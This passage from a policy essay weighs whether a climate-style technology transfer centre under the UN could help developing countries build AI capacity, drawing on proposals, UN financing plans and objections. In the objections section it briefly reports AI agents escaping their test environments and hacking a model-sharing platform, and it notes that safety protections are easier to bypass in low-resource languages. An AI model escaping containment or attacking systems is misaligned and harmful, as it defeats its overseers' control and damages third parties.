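UNCTAD does not estimate what this facility would cost, but an earlier plan for a "CERN for AI" gives some idea of the scale. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) describes a proposal by LAION, an open-source AI group, for a supercomputing centre with at least 100,000 advanced chips, run by the United States and its allies. CERN can afford its machines because its member states must contribute every year. An AI facility that depended on voluntary contributions would have the same unreliable income as the CTCN and far higher fixed costs.

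Separating advice from computing also makes things harder for countries that need both. A health ministry might finish a study with the AI centre and then have to apply to another institution for computing time, much as countries now have to start a new application at the Green Climate Fund after working with the CTCN.

### Designs that start elsewhere

Two years before UNCTAD's report, Maas and Villalobos reviewed 49 proposals for new international AI institutions and listed the CTCN among examples that no one had yet applied to AI but that "could be promising". They mentioned it only once, alongside UNIDO, its former co-host, in a group of institutions that distribute the benefits of a technology. The group's better-known members are Gavi, which supplies vaccines to poor countries, and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. Unlike the CTCN, both can pay for the goods that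 people need.

In 2023 Lewis Ho and colleagues proposed an institution closer to Gavi. Their "Frontier AI Collaborative" would use money from member states and development programmes to buy or develop advanced AI systems, or obtain them from AI companies, and give countries access to them. As Maas and Villalobos explain, access would also be a reward for joining an international system of AI rules. Ho and colleagues acknowledged that their plan might spread dangerous technology and might still fail to help the people who have least access to AI.

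Oliver Guest, Robert Trager and others have looked to nuclear agreements as models for AI governance. Of this work, Stafford and Trager's is the most relevant to technology transfer. They argue that when one country is far ahead, all sides can gain from a bargain in which the leader shares its technology and the lagging countries stop racing to develop it. Unlike the climate bargain, this one depends on the lagging countries believing that they cannot catch up.

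Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, divide the field by what countries would receive. Rich countries and companies could share:

- the resources for developing AI, such as chips, data, skilled people and technical knowledge;
- access to finished systems, through applications, paid connections to a company's models or models that anyone can download;
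- the money that AI earns, through a share of profits or tax revenue.

UNCTAD's centre would cover only part of the first item. Dennis and colleagues do not choose a best option, because the right one depends on the aim. A government that wants cheaper public services may be content with access to a foreign model, but one that wants to avoid depending on foreign companies will want its own skills and computing power.

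Dennis and colleagues also ask whether such an institution is necessary. Software spreads more easily than physical equipment, and by early 2025 people in most countries could already use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. But people need a computer and a reliable connection to use these chatbots. Dennis and colleagues therefore recommend starting with basic digital infrastructure and with AI applications for development goals, which carry little risk, while governments discuss the more ambitious options. A body like the CTCN could help plan this infrastructure.

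In *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) argue for putting the UN at the centre of AI governance. They led the work for the World Internet Conference, with a writing group from Chinese institutions. They look for precedents in international arrangements including trade law and the Global Environment Facility. The Facility is a useful comparison because it finances projects.

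### The UN's network and its missing fund

In 2024, the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI recommended a capacity-building network and a global fund. The network now exists, but the fund does not.

Saudi Arabia and Kenya started the work on the network, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* (2026). By July 2026 the UN had formally launched it in Geneva. Governments nominate centres to take part. *Empowering Nations for Inclusive Prosperity in the Era of AI*, an event note from UNGA Guide, describes a plan for universities, companies and governments to contribute in kind. Such contributions need no new budget, but donors will tend to offer what they have to spare.

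So far this network looks more like the CTCN's Network than its Centre. Mehdi Snene, a senior UN official for digital technology, said in Fudan University's *AI capacity building must turn global cooperation into measurable impact* (2026) that the network must produce measurable projects and "not exist merely for the sake of networking". Snene also called for ways to match resources to countries' needs, which is the Centre's job in the CTCN. Even with a Centre, many Network members have never contributed to the CTCN's work.

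The fund originated in the Global Digital Compact, in which governments asked the Secretary-General for voluntary ways to finance AI capacity building. In reply, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (United Nations, 2025) sorts countries into five tiers. Countries in the lowest tier have unreliable electricity and internet connections, few experts and usually no national AI strategy. Countries in the highest tier build their own leading models. To leave the lowest tier, a country needs a minimum of computing power, data and skills, the ability to reuse existing models, and a national AI centre to coordinate the work.

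The tiers are a better starting point than one standard service for all developing countries, and they show where CTCN-style help would fit. In 2024, 59 per cent of UN member states and 84 per cent of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy. The United Nations reports growing demand for help with writing these strategies. Technical assistance bodies ordinarily do this kind of work, although a strategy without funding may change very little.

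Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* lists several ways to raise and spend the money. Bonds backed by donors' future pledges could make money available sooner, and creditors could cancel a country's debts if it spent the savings on AI capacity. The fund could also tie grants to agreed results. Donors would like this, but the CTCN's long struggle to measure its effects suggests that it would be hard to do well. The poorest countries are also the least able to spend their own money before a grant arrives.

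UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026) reported that Secretary-General António Guterres set a $3 billion target for the fund at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. That is less than the amount the Green Climate Fund approved in 2025. Nine months later, allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) still described the fund as something Guterres "has proposed". Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide whether to keep seeking the money.

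Demand for help is high. Delegations from 163 countries attended the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, and CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* lists capacity and infrastructure among the recurring themes. But the countries with the most to contribute disagree about the UN's role. At the Security Council in September, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). A centre that only gave advice might avoid this objection because it would have no governing powers.

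China has set up a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which began in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries (Mills, 2026, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*). Some US officials want to promote American AI abroad to limit rivals' influence. Developing countries may therefore receive several offers of help, each tied to one country's technology. This strengthens the case for a UN centre that sells no technology of its own and could compare the offers.

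### Two trials of the idea

Governments have already closely copied the CTCN's structure in another institution, the Santiago Network, which they created in Madrid in December 2019. The network connects developing countries with experts on loss and damage, the harm from climate change that countries can no longer avoid.

The Santiago Network was slow to start even though it had the CTCN as a precedent. Governments agreed on its functions in 2021 and its structure in 2022. In June 2023 they failed to choose between two prospective hosts, the Caribbean Development Bank and a partnership of UNOPS and the UN's disaster risk office. They chose the partnership that December, four years after the Madrid conference. The CTCN took about three years to start work after the Cancún decision. The pandemic explains part of the Santiago Network's delay, since it pushed the 2020 conference to 2021, but the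 dispute over the host was unrelated and could easily recur with an AI institution.

The Santiago Network's board first met in March 2024, and the first request for help came from Vanuatu. The network has had too little time to deliver much, so its experience is better evidence of how long governments take to set up such a body than of how well the model works. Governments created the network before ChatGPT existed and chose a host after ChatGPT had passed 100 million users.

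The other trial took place inside the Technology Mechanism. In 2023 the TEC and the CTCN began the AI for Climate Action initiative, which promotes the use of AI against climate change in developing countries. It combines policy work and training with an award for AI projects. At COP 30 the award went to a project from Laos that helps farmers manage irrigation.

The initiative started much faster than the Santiago Network because it needed no new host or board. Adding AI to an existing institution may therefore be the quickest way to begin. But training and a prize are the easier parts of building capacity. An award goes to people who already have the skills to build something, and the least developed countries have few such people. The initiative also covers only climate, so it doesn't test how the CTCN's methods would work for hospitals, schools or tax offices.

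### Objections and replies

A few companies control most of what an AI centre would want to transfer. UNCTAD reports that Nvidia had 90 per cent of the market for graphics processors, the main type of AI chip, in late 2024, and that Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft controlled over two thirds of the cloud market. A centre could not make these companies sell on better terms. Governments can also block sales, and Dennis and colleagues point out that export controls on advanced chips slow the spread of AI. The remedies from the climate dispute over patents would be of little use, because in most countries companies cannot patent an AI algorithm as such, and a compulsory licence would not force a company to hand over a model it keeps secret.

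Developing countries can adapt AI models that anyone is allowed to download, and UNCTAD suggests that they negotiate in groups to get better terms for cloud services. An advisory centre could support both. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, told the UN's Bridgetown summit in November 2026 that a buyer's ability to cut off an AI system in an emergency "has to be a condition of the sale" (allAfrica). A small country would struggle to obtain such a clause alone, but a centre could draft one for many countries to demand together. These measures would not help a country obtain chips it is not allowed to buy.

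The United Nations considers a minimum of computing power, storage, electricity and internet access essential, but a CTCN-style centre would provide advice and none of these. The UN's scientific panel on AI partly addresses this gap in a brief of November 2026. According to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, the panel found that countries need not build leading models to benefit, and that AI applications for specific tasks have already had documented benefits in health and agriculture. Expertise, relevant data and effective institutions also matter.

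A country needs far less compute to use or adapt an existing model than to train a new one. For the poorest countries, the United Nations suggests combining a small amount of local computing power with cloud services. Advice could save such a country from buying a data centre it cannot keep running. Even where the objection exaggerates the need for chips, it is right about the need for money. Someone has to pay the cloud bill every month, and private investors are unlikely to because expected returns in these countries are too low.

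Some AI capabilities are dangerous to spread, whereas solar panels rarely are. The Center on International Cooperation reports that AI agents built by OpenAI escaped their test environments in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. France told the Security Council that AI makes expertise in biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain. Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing AI could make dangerous systems more widely available or intensify competition between developers.

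This objection is serious for the Frontier AI Collaborative, which would give access to the most advanced systems, but much weaker for a centre that helps a ministry forecast harvests. Leaving countries without expertise is also dangerous. The scientific panel found that users can get past a model's safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data (UN Innovation Network). Speakers of those languages are best placed to find such faults, so teaching them to test models would make AI safer in their own countries and give developers useful information. A centre could start with this kind of work and refuse requests that involve dangerous capabilities, though it would need staff who can recognise them.

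The CTCN's slowness would do more damage in AI than in climate work, because a study comparing AI models could be out of date before the experts were hired. New international institutions also take a long time to create. The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *United Nations System White Paper on AI Governance* (2024) contrasts this delay with the pace of the technology and advises building on work that UN agencies already do.

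Some of what a country needs, such as rules on data, trained civil servants and records in local languages, stays useful when a better model appears. For more urgent questions, a centre could employ its own experts and let them answer without a tender. The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination recommends that the UN develop more in-house AI expertise, and UNIDO and UNOPS proposed a similar quick advisory track in their losing bid to host the CTCN. But AI companies can pay such experts far more than the UN can, so a centre on the CTCN's budget could probably hire only a few.
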